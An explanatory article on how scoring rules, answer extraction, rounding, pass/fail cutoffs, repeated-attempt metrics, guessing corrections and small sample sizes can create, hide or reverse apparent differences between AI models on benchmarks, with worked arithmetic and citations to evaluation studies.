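# How scoring rules, rounding and sample size create false differences between AI models

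## How a model's answer becomes a score

People compare AI models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a method for marking the answers. Most benchmarks for language models (AI systems that take in text and produce text) cover one field, such as school mathematics or computer security, and the result is usually a single number, the percentage of items a model got right. A leaderboard ranks models by that number. Developers quote benchmark scores to show that a new model beats its rivals, and people also use the scores to help decide which model to deploy and with what safeguards.

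A model's score depends on the model itself and on many decisions by the people who built and ran the test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that a single such decision could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Evaluators have no settled conventions to follow. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

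A scoring artifact is a difference between two models' scores that comes from the scoring procedure or from chance, with no matching difference in what the models can do.

### One question, from prompt to rank

A benchmark might include the question "If two litres of paint cover six doors, how many litres does one door take?" The reference answer stored with it is 1/3, though it could have been stored as 0.333 instead. If the stored answer is wrong, every model that solves the question loses a point.

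The tester puts the question in a prompt with instructions and often a few solved examples. If the instructions asked for decimals and the reference answer were "1/3", a model that followed them could not give the reference answer.

The model then writes a reply, using the length limit and randomness setting the evaluator has already chosen. A number called a seed fixes the random choices in one run, and changing it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Setting the randomness to zero does not remove all of the variation, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies. The way a provider batches requests can still alter the text. Some tests also put a scaffold around the model, which is a program that lets it use tools and work in steps. A scaffold with a calculator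 would probably help the model that is worst at arithmetic the most.

Suppose a model replies, "Each door takes 2/6, or 1/3, of a litre. Check: 6 times 1/3 is 2." A person can see that the answer is 1/3, but a program needs a rule for finding it. Applying that rule is called answer extraction. A rule that takes the last number in the reply would return 2, and the model's correct answer would be marked wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) includes another step between extraction and marking, called normalization, which converts variants such as 18, $18 and 18.0 to a single form. A correct answer written in a form the programmer did not foresee is marked wrong.

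The program then compares the extracted answer with the reference. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise, so "0.333" scores 0 against "1/3". Comparing the two as numbers is more forgiving, but someone has to set a tolerance. The decimal 0.333 is about 0.0003 less than one third, so it would pass with a tolerance of 0.001 but fail with a tolerance of 0.0001. For longer answers, such as explanations or advice, evaluators often use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Their choice of judge and instructions can affect the score, because a lenient judge will pass answers that a strict one fails.

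Multiple choice avoids much of this trouble because the model only has to pick from listed options, but it can also guess correctly. The chance level is the average score from blind guessing, 25% with four options, so a score of 30% indicates very little knowledge. The order of the options also matters. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to draft four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan, and the model put the correct answer in position A 84% of the time. A model taking the test could therefore have scored 84% by always answering A. After the researchers shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.9%.

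The evaluator then averages the item scores, usually by adding up the ones and zeros and dividing by the number of items. The result depends on whether that number includes replies that the program could not read. Leaving them out raises the score, sometimes absurdly. In one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, a model gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, so it scored 100.0% with unreadable replies left out and 0.2% with them included. The score also depends on how the questions are weighted. One model in the Taiwan study scored 82.2% on about 254,000 examination questions when each question counted equally, but about 80% when Huang and colleagues gave small subjects more weight, because the model was weaker in the small legal and administrative subjects than in the large medical ones.

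Some benchmarks use a formula other than a plain average. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines tests in which models try to make software run faster. In one of them, SWE-fficiency, each of 498 tasks gets a ratio that compares the model's speed-up with that of a reference solution. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is 498 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The lowest allowed ratio is 0.001, whose reciprocal is 1,000. A model that matched the reference on 497 tasks and got the lowest ratio on the other would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or about 0.33. If the benchmark counted successes instead, the same model would score 99.8%.

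Publishers then round the scores. Two models on the Taiwan examination leaderboard both appear as 66.7%, although they differ by 0.06 percentage points, or about 13 of 22,021 questions. Rounding can also widen a gap. Scores of 66.4% and 66.6% become 66% and 67% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

The last step is to rank the models. This requires knowing whether a higher or lower score is better, since some benchmarks report accuracy and others report average error. A rank also doesn't show the size of the gap, so a model that leads by 0.06 points is ranked first just like one that leads by ten.

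Berriche and colleagues write everything up to the average as one nested function:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the set of items, P the prompt, I the procedure for running model m, E the extraction and marking, and A the aggregation into one number. Each step uses the output of the one nested inside it, so an error in P or I affects the final score even when E and A are correct. Changing any of the five can change S for the same model.

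### False gaps, hidden gaps and reversals

The table shows two invented models taking a five-problem test. Each solves four problems, but model A writes fractions where model B writes decimals.

| Item | Reference | Model A writes | Model B writes | Exact match (A, B) | Compared as numbers (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
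| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Score | | | | 80%, 40% | 80%, 80% |

Exact match puts model A 40 points ahead, but there is no gap if the purpose is to count solved problems. Small changes to the table produce the other two kinds of error. If model B answers 7 on the last item, it solves all five problems, one more than model A. Exact match still gives B 60% and A 80%, while the numerical comparison puts B ahead. A reversal is a change in which of two models scores higher when only the scoring procedure changes. If model B also writes 3/4 on item 3, exact match gives both models 80% and hides the real gap of one problem in five.

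Whether the 40-point gap is an artifact depends on the benchmark's stated purpose. If the prompt asked for fractions, a low score for ignoring that request is legitimate in a test of instruction-following but misleading in a test of arithmetic. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which includes Korean and English tests, counts unreadable answers as wrong because following a format is partly an ability to follow instructions in that language. The study also rescored the responses with an improved Korean extraction rule, to check that extraction had not caused the differences between the Korean and English rankings. Berriche and colleagues found no such justification for counting format errors in their eight cybersecurity benchmarks, none of which treats format compliance as part of what it tests.

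### Random and systematic error

Scores can contain random and systematic error, and more data reduces only the random error. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item, with no consistent direction, while systematic error shifts results the same way each time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains this distinction for models that label texts.

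A benchmark score depends partly on luck, both in the random seed and in the choice of questions. With a different five problems, model A might have solved three or five. Random error shrinks as the number of questions grows, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The size of the error also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of statistical guidance for evaluators, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy are more uncertain because they have to allow for luck in the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark's own questions when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

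Systematic error behaves differently. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through a case in which an AI judge grades the old and new versions of a product. Say the old version truly handles 63% of tasks well and the new one 65%, a gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90% of good answers and mistakenly passes 5% of bad ones. It will then report

- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
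- new version: 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25%

The reported gain is 1.7 points, smaller than the true gain of 2.0. Suppose that the judge is slightly worse at recognizing good answers from the new version, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, and passes only 87% of them. The new version's figure becomes 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%, and the reported result is a loss of 0.25 points. Adding tasks would not correct this error because, as Schultzberg points out, a larger sample only makes the biased estimate more precise.

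The arithmetic also shows that systematic errors matter most for a comparison when they depend on the model. A judge that is equally inaccurate for both models shrinks the gap but keeps its sign, and a penalty that takes the same number of points from every model cancels out when the scores are subtracted. Huang and colleagues note that, on their own leaderboard, an error that affects only some models looks just like a difference in capability. Exact match is such an error in the invented table, where it lowers model B's score by two items and leaves model A's unchanged.

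### Changing only the scoring

A researcher can test whether scoring produced a gap between models by scoring the same outputs a different way and checking whether the gap remains. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring, as opposed to re-generation, in which the models write new answers. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the scoring. In the table, the 40-point gap falls to zero when the program compares numbers instead of strings of characters.

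If a gap between models disappears under another reasonable scoring rule, the original rule created it. Even if the gap remains, a different change to the scoring might still remove it. This test doesn't show which rule is better, so people also have to read a sample of the answers. Verma recommends checking any extraction rule against answers that humans have labelled. Evaluators should apply the same rule to every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science insists on the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to measure the best each model can do.

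The Taiwan benchmark allows a comparison between re-scoring a model's stored answers and running the model again. An early prompt showed the answer format with a Chinese ordinal character in place of a letter from A to D. One large model, Mistral-Large-675B, answered in ordinals, which the extraction program could not read, and it came last with 58.2%. With the same prompt, another model lost only 17 of its 60,389 responses. Translating Mistral's ordinals back into letters gave a predicted score of 83.4%. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompt and ran the model again, it scored 83.9% and came first among the models they had tested at that point. Re-scoring had recovered nearly the whole loss because the stored text contained the right answers.

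Rescoring saved replies often cannot show how a model would have scored under different settings. Verma ran one model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the maximum length of a reply. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Changing the scoring rule could not fix the short replies, because they were cut off before the model reached an answer. Testing a different prompt also requires a new run, because the model would produce different text.

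Rescoring stored answers also cannot measure the effect of chance, which takes new items or repeated runs to estimate. The answers come from one set of items and one set of random choices, and any luck in them remains under every scoring rule. When Berriche and colleagues applied a standardized procedure to all eight of their benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Resampling the questions showed that chance in the selection of questions could not explain those moves. But the procedure changed the prompts and length limits as well as the scoring, so the models had to answer again, and the rank changes cannot be attributed to scoring alone.

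## What arithmetic shows about rounding, cutoffs and all-or-nothing scoring

Experiments on real models seldom change only the scoring rule, but an invented example can. We can set each model's ability in advance and calculate the score a rule would give it, so any mismatch between ability and score must come from the rule. Such examples also show exactly when a rule can enlarge, hide or reverse a gap between models.

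### Score steps and rounding

On a test of N items, each marked right or wrong, one more correct answer raises the score by 1/N. This smallest possible change, the score step, is 3.33 percentage points on a 30-item test and 0.51 points on a 198-item test. Two models that each take the 30-item test once therefore either tie or differ by at least 3.33 points. Averaging repeated runs makes the step smaller, at 0.67 points for five runs of the 30-item test, but the test still contains only 30 different questions.

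A lead that looks substantial can come from very few attempts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on office-style jobs, which they did by sending requests to simulated web services. Each model made 55 attempts at the longest jobs, so one attempt counted for 1.82 percentage points. GPT-5.5 came first with 72.7% (40 successes), 3.6 points ahead of two models that tied for second with 69.1% (38 successes each).

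Rounding to whole percentages then distorts the gap again. It can widen a small gap to a full point, or hide a gap of 0.9 points, because 84.5 and 85.4 both become 85. Each score moves by at most half a point, so the gap can change by at most one point. On the 198-item test, 167, 168 and 169 correct answers give 84.34%, 84.85% and 85.35%, which round to 84, 85 and 85. The first extra correct answer appears to add a point and the second appears to add nothing. With 100 items or fewer, rounding to whole percentages cannot turn a difference into a tie, because each answer changes the score by at least one point.

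Rounding scores before averaging them can put the weaker model ahead. For example, a model that scores 60.4, 70.4 and 80.4 in three subjects averages 70.4, while a rival that scores 60.6, 69.6 and 80.6 averages 70.3. If the publisher rounds each subject score to a whole number before averaging, the first model gets 70.0 and the rival gets 70.7. Rounding only the final score cannot cause this reversal, because the higher of two numbers never rounds to the lower result.

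### Answers with several parts

Many tasks ask for several things at once, such as the fields of a form or the steps of a procedure, and exact match gives credit only if all of them are right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets two parts right with probability p × p and all L parts right with probability p^L. Here are the results for two models that differ by five points on each part:

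| Parts in the answer (L) | Model with p = 0.90 | Model with p = 0.95 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 59.9% | 25.0 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.2 |

The models are the same in every row. The gap between their scores is widest at 13 parts, at about 26 points, and then shrinks because both scores approach zero. But the ratio between the scores keeps growing. At 50 parts the better model scores about 15 times as high as the other, so dividing the scores gives a very different impression from subtracting them.

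The same formula can make steady progress look sudden, which matters for the debate about "emergent" abilities that seem to appear all at once in larger models. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) calculate how much an exact-match rule delays the apparent arrival of an ability. Suppose a model of size λ makes an error on each part of a task with probability at most a/λ^α, where a and α are constants. With k parts, the probability of at least one error is at most ka/λ^α. To bring this limit back down to a/λ^α, the model must be k^(1/α) times as large. For ten parts and α = 0.5, it must be 100 times as large. Alpay and Alakkad also tested a set of language models on a task with several fields to fill in. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single model crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly.

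These calculations assume that the parts succeed or fail independently, which they rarely do. A model that misreads a question may get every part wrong. If two models each write 100 answers of ten parts, one might make 100 errors, all in the same ten answers, while the other makes only 50, each in a different answer. The second model gets 95% of the parts right and the first gets 90%, yet the second completes only 50 answers and the first completes 90. This reversal could not happen if the parts were independent, because the share of complete answers would be p^L, which always rises with p. When the parts are not independent, that share can lie anywhere between 1 − L(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p.

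*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements by language models in industry, also warns that p^L assumes independence. If p is the average accuracy of the parts in a set of answers, clustered errors cannot push the share of complete answers in that set below p^L, because packing a fixed number of errors into fewer answers leaves more answers complete. The paper says they can, which could be true if p comes from somewhere else, such as short tasks that are easier than the same steps inside a long one.

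The formula p^L explains why long answers score badly, but the score it predicts can be too low or too high. The longest jobs in Wan and colleagues' test chain 20 subtasks, and GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them singly. Independence predicts that it would pass 0.949^20, or about 35%, of the full chains, but it passed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to grading, because the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier steps it depends on. They also think that a model that does well on the early part of a job tends to do well on the rest. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had models repeat a simple deterministic operation many times and found that accuracy over the whole sequence fell faster than independence predicts. The error rate per step grew with the length of the sequence, and accuracy collapsed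 at lengths that ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

Exact match also ignores how wrong an answer is. *Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that label texts with emotions. The usual metric gives them no credit for "disgust" when the reference is "anger". In simulations, that metric hardly changed as the wrong labels moved further from the right ones. In another simulation, it scored a crude rule of thumb above a classifier whose mistakes were all near misses. A metric with partial credit did not, but it requires someone to decide how similar anger and disgust are.

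### Cutoffs on a continuous scale

A cutoff turns a quantity, such as the quality of an answer, into a pass or a fail. If quality across items follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the pass rate depends only on the mean, the standard deviation (sd, the typical distance from the mean) and the cutoff.

pass rate = Φ((mean − cutoff)/sd)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. It is 50% at z = 0 and 84% at z = 1. Consider a steady model A and an erratic model B:

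| | Mean quality | sd | Pass rate at cutoff 0.5 | Pass rate at cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 84% | 2% |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 58% | 16% |

Model A leads by 26 points at the lower cutoff and trails by 14 at the higher one. Its answers are nearly all decent but almost never excellent, whereas model B writes many poor answers and some very good ones. (The normal curve is an approximation here, since about 5% of model B's curve falls outside a scale from 0 to 1.)

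Setting the two pass rates equal gives the cutoff at which the order changes:

cutoff = (sd of B × mean of A − sd of A × mean of B)/(sd of B − sd of A)

For these models, the crossing is at 0.095/0.15, or 0.63, where both pass 37% of items. If the standard deviations are equal, the denominator is zero and no reversal can occur. If they are nearly equal, the crossing may be off the end of the scale. With standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.11 and the means unchanged, it would be at 1.1. For curves of any shape, a reversal is impossible when one model has at least as many answers as the other above every level of quality.

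Even when the cutoff can't reverse the ranking, it changes the size of the gap. If both models have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the means stay at 0.60 and 0.55, the gap is about 20 points with a cutoff halfway between the means and less than 2 points with a cutoff of 0.8. Cutoffs near the middle of the scores magnify differences between models, which nearly disappear when the cutoff is very easy or very hard.

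Education researchers met this problem long before language models existed. The No Child Left Behind Act required American states to set a "proficient" test score, and schools then reported the percentage of pupils above it. Andrew Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, argued that these percentages misrepresent trends, gaps between groups and changes in those gaps. Suppose two groups of pupils have average scores of +0.5 and −0.5 standard deviations, and every pupil gains half a standard deviation. The true gap stays at one standard deviation. With a cutoff at −0.5, the gap in the percentage proficient falls from 34 points to 24. With a cutoff at 1.0, it rises from 24 points to 34. One state could therefore report that the weaker group was catching up and another that it was falling behind, even if their pupils had identical scores. The same arithmetic applies to two developers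 whose models improve equally between releases.

A rating scale from 1 to 5 has several cutoffs. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) examined articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", a common type of rating scale. Every article that analysed ordered ratings treated the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The paper showed that this can produce a difference between groups that are equal, miss a difference that exists, or reverse the order of the groups.

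To see how the order reverses, assume that a rater has a continuous impression of quality and rounds it to the nearest rating from 1 to 5. The average rating is then 1 plus the pass rates at cutoffs of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Suppose one model's answers have a mean quality of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's have a mean of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2. The first model's pass rates are 100%, 100%, 98% and 50%, for an average rating of 4.48. The second model's are 96%, 89%, 77% and 60%, for an average of 4.23, although its mean quality is higher. Its average is lower because its best answers, which lie far above 5, are counted as 5, while most of its bad answers count in full.

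Collecting more ratings doesn't help. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ratings of each item did not reduce the problem. They recommend an ordered-probit model, which estimates the underlying mean and spread together with the boundaries between ratings. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) published a tutorial on these models with free software. The model assumes that the underlying quality follows a normal curve, and it is useful only if quality above the top rating has value. If a 5 means "fully solves the user's problem", the average rating may be closer to what the evaluator wants to know.

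### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often let a model try each item several times. Under an any-of-k rule, the item counts as a success if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the model scores 1 − (1 − p)^k. Under an all-of-k rule, every attempt must succeed, so the score is p^k, the same formula as for an answer with k parts. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a family of metrics between these two, which require a chosen share of the k attempts to succeed and so set a cutoff on the number of successes.

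Two models with success rates of 1% and 2% are one point apart on a single attempt. Under any-of-100 scoring, where one success in 100 attempts is enough, they score 63% and 87%, a gap of 23 points before rounding. Under any-of-500, both score above 99%. All-of-100 scoring, which requires every attempt to succeed, similarly widens the gap between high success rates, turning 98% and 99% into 13% and 37%.

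Both formulas rise with p, so neither can reverse the ranking of two models on a single item. The ranking can reverse when evaluators average over items of different difficulty. For example, model A might succeed on 90% of attempts at half the items and never on the rest, while model B succeeds on 30% of attempts at every item.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45% | 30% |
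| Any of 10 | 50% | 97% |
| All of 10 | 17% | 0.0006% |

Model A's any-of-k score can never exceed 50%, however many attempts it makes. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) states that as k grows, the any-of-k score approaches the share of items the model has any chance of solving. With enough attempts, an item the model solves once in a thousand tries counts as much as one it always solves.

Evaluators have to estimate these scores from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts succeeded, they could put c/n into the formula in place of p, but the result is too low on average. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) uses the standard unbiased estimate, which is 1 minus the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. With two successes in five attempts and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate is 0.70. Putting 2/5 into the formula instead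 gives 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. The error from this simpler method shrinks as n grows, so it could create a false gap between two equally good models if the evaluator ran one of them more often.

The choice of scoring rule has large effects on real leaderboards. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times. Their 19 models looked nearly equal under any-of-5, where they spanned 7 points, but they spanned about 20 points on the average attempt and 44 under all-of-5. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when four tries across a group all had to succeed. At those single-try rates, four independent tries would all succeed 85% to 92% of the time, so most of the drop follows from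 the rule. The models still fail that often in a job that needs four successes, but the lower score doesn't reveal a separate weakness that the single-try score missed.

### Guessing

Any-of-k scoring is especially misleading for multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. Guessing also distorts single-attempt scores, though to a lesser degree.

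If a model knows the answers to a share s of the items and guesses the rest, with a chance c of getting each guess right, its expected score is s + (1 − s)c, which equals c + (1 − c)s. The lowest expected score is therefore c, and the expected difference between two models is multiplied by 1 − c. Two models that know 60% and 40% of the answers would be expected to score 70% and 55% on questions with four options, and 80% and 70% on questions with two. The 20-point gap in what they know shrinks to 15 points with four options and 10 with two.

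Solving the equation for s reverses the compression. If a is the observed score, then

s = (a − c)/(1 − c)

so a score of 70% with four options becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies this formula to each question because its questions have different numbers of options. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, uses a chance correction for the same reason. A score of 0.5 is no evidence of knowledge when the chance level is 1/2, but it is when the chance level is 1/4.

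The correction can change the order of the models only when items have different numbers of options. If every item has the same number, it widens all gaps by the same factor. For example, a test might have five two-option and five five-option questions. Model A gets all five two-option questions and two five-option questions right, for a raw score of 70%. Model B gets three two-option questions and all five five-option questions right, for 80%. Under the correction, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer loses 1 point on a two-option question and 0.25 on a five-option question. Model A ends with 62.5% and model B with 60%. The raw score included full credit for model B's three right answers on the two-option questions, where random guessing would average 2.5.

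The correction assumes blind guessing, but a model that can't identify the right answer can often rule out some options. If it can always eliminate two of four, its chance of guessing correctly is 1/2. A model that can answer only 40% of the questions without guessing then scores 70%, the same as a blind guesser that can answer 60%, and both get a corrected score of 60%. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes measuring this advantage, which it calls elimination credit, as the drop in a model's accuracy when the options of several questions are put into one pool. With five four-option questions, the model has to find each answer among 20 candidates. The chance of guessing one answer falls from 1/4 to 1/20, and the chance of guessing all five falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

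Evaluators can also ask the same question repeatedly and require a correct answer every time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a blind guesser has about a 0.0000001 probability of getting a five-option question right ten times out of ten. That figure assumes each guess is independent. A model that always guesses the same option would pass the ten-out-of-ten rule on a fifth of the questions it doesn't know, if the correct answers are spread evenly over the options.

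### Possible and actual artifacts

These calculations prove that an artifact can occur. Showing that one has occurred in a published comparison requires data beyond the headline score, such as marks for each part of an answer, quality scores before the cutoff, or the success rate on each item.

Any-of-k scoring counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers had noticed that language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, beat the versions without this training on one attempt but often fell behind when k was large. This is arithmetically possible. If training lowers a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.01%, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. Yang re-examined nine public models to test whether the data supported both a lead at small k and a deficit at large k, after accounting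 for luck in sampling. Only one model passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for making nine comparisons.

The limit on reply length also affected the curves. One pair of models showed no reversal with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a well-supported one at 32,000. The shortest limit cut off 30.6% of the original model's replies and 12.2% of the trained model's. Using the longest limit on 1,060 new competition problems, Yang confirmed reversals for two small models and found no supported deficit for two larger ones. Some of the reversals were therefore real, but the shape of a curve was not enough to identify them.

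A large effect from an all-or-nothing rule doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. A payment with the correct amount but the wrong account number is useless. Any-of-k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate programs automatically and keep one that works. Wan and colleagues prefer all-of-k for agents that change records in live systems, where a failed attempt may do damage before anyone can retry.

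Sometimes both readings of a score are reasonable. Wan and colleagues examined 219 failed attempts at their longest jobs, after setting aside two groups of jobs with suspect instructions. In 169, the agent made all the required changes in the simulated services but then reported a wrong or incomplete answer. A customer who needed the answer would call those attempts failures, but a researcher testing whether the agent could carry out 20 linked steps would count most of the work as done. The researcher could do this because the benchmark records the check on the changes separately from the check on the answer.

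## How many items a comparison needs

The invented examples above fixed each model's success rate in advance. An evaluator sees only the answers to a limited number of items, and two equally good models will usually get slightly different scores by luck. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. If a model answers each item correctly with probability p, independently of the other items, the standard error of its score on N items is

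√(p(1 − p)/N)

The evaluator doesn't know p, so they use the observed score instead. Because N is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

When two models take separate tests, the luck in both scores affects the gap between them, and the standard error of the gap is

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/N_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/N_B)

Suppose model A gets 24 of 30 items right and model B gets 21. Their scores of 80% and 70% have standard errors of 7.3 and 8.4 points, and the 10-point gap between them has a standard error of 11.1 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from about −12 to +32 points. Model A could therefore be far better than model B or somewhat worse.

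### Giving both models the same items

Most benchmarks give every model the same items, which allows a paired comparison. Suppose that, on 30 items, both models are right on 20, both are wrong on five, only model A is right on four, and only model B is right on one. The 25 items on which they agree don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the five disagreements would be like a coin toss, and five tosses split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 in 12 of 32 possible sequences, giving a p-value of 0.375. This is the sign test, which for right-or-wrong answers is the exact form of McNemar's test. Even a 5 to 0 split would have a p-value of 0.0625, so five disagreements can never reach the usual 5% threshold.

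The paired interval is still much narrower than the first one. Each item scores +1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.10, the variance is 5/30 − 0.10² = 0.157, and the standard error is √(0.157/30) = 0.072, or 7.2 points. The interval runs from about −4 to +24 points.

Pairing helps because the variance of a difference equals the sum of the two separate variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is positive when models tend to succeed on the same items, which happens when some items are hard for every model. If models tended to succeed on different items, pairing would widen the interval. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two calculations on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the one for separate samples typically needed 2.15 times as many items as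 the paired one. The paired calculation requires each model's result on every item, so a reader who has only two headline percentages must use the wider interval.

### When the usual interval fails

The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which describes averages well only when N is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes, N = 3, 10, 30 and 100. At N = 100, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers many times, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

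A perfect score shows the problem at its worst. If a model gets 30 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/30), which is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error at each candidate accuracy θ instead of at the observed score. It keeps every θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors. For a perfect score the boundary is where

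1 − θ = 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/30)

and the solution is θ = 30/(30 + 1.96²), or about 89%. A model with a perfect score on 30 items might therefore fail one item in nine.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If the prior treats all accuracies as equally plausible and the model answers S of N items correctly, the updated belief is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 30 out of 30, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. In the simulations, both this method and Wilson's came close to their stated coverage at every sample size.

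There is less agreement about paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran later simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items and preferred the Bonett–Price interval. It had better worst-case coverage, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. The Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction, then applies the ordinary paired formula. For the two models above, it gives an interval of −6.5 to +25.3 points. Arawjo also recommends Wilson's interval for a single score and advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. On paired right-or-wrong data, none of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

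### Clustered items and the wider population

All these formulas assume the items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and one misreading may cause a model to get all of them wrong. If each passage has m questions and the results within a passage have correlation r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 60 passages of five questions each and r = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the score from these 300 questions is about as precise as one from 136 independent questions.

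Evaluators can correct for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals built this way still contained the true value too rarely on small datasets. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each passage its own success rate had the right coverage at every dataset size tested.

What counts as one independent observation can determine whether a comparison distinguishes between models. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed the answers of 15 models to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used 100 questions per subject and asked each with 100 different prompts. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they averaged the answers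 within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the observations, many of the models' uncertainty intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The average gap between any two models was the same in both analyses. The first analysis supports conclusions about these questions and prompts, while the second supports conclusions about new subjects of the same kind.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST guidance mentioned earlier (AI 800-3), shows that accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items (benchmark accuracy) and accuracy on similar items in general (generalized accuracy) need different error calculations. If a model always solves 80 of a benchmark's 100 items and never solves the other 20, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate of generalized accuracy,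 the same 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, because another 100 items might have been easier or harder. The usual formula gives 4 points in both cases, which makes the interval for benchmark accuracy far too wide. Running a model more times on each item can shrink the error in benchmark accuracy towards zero, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from the choice of items.

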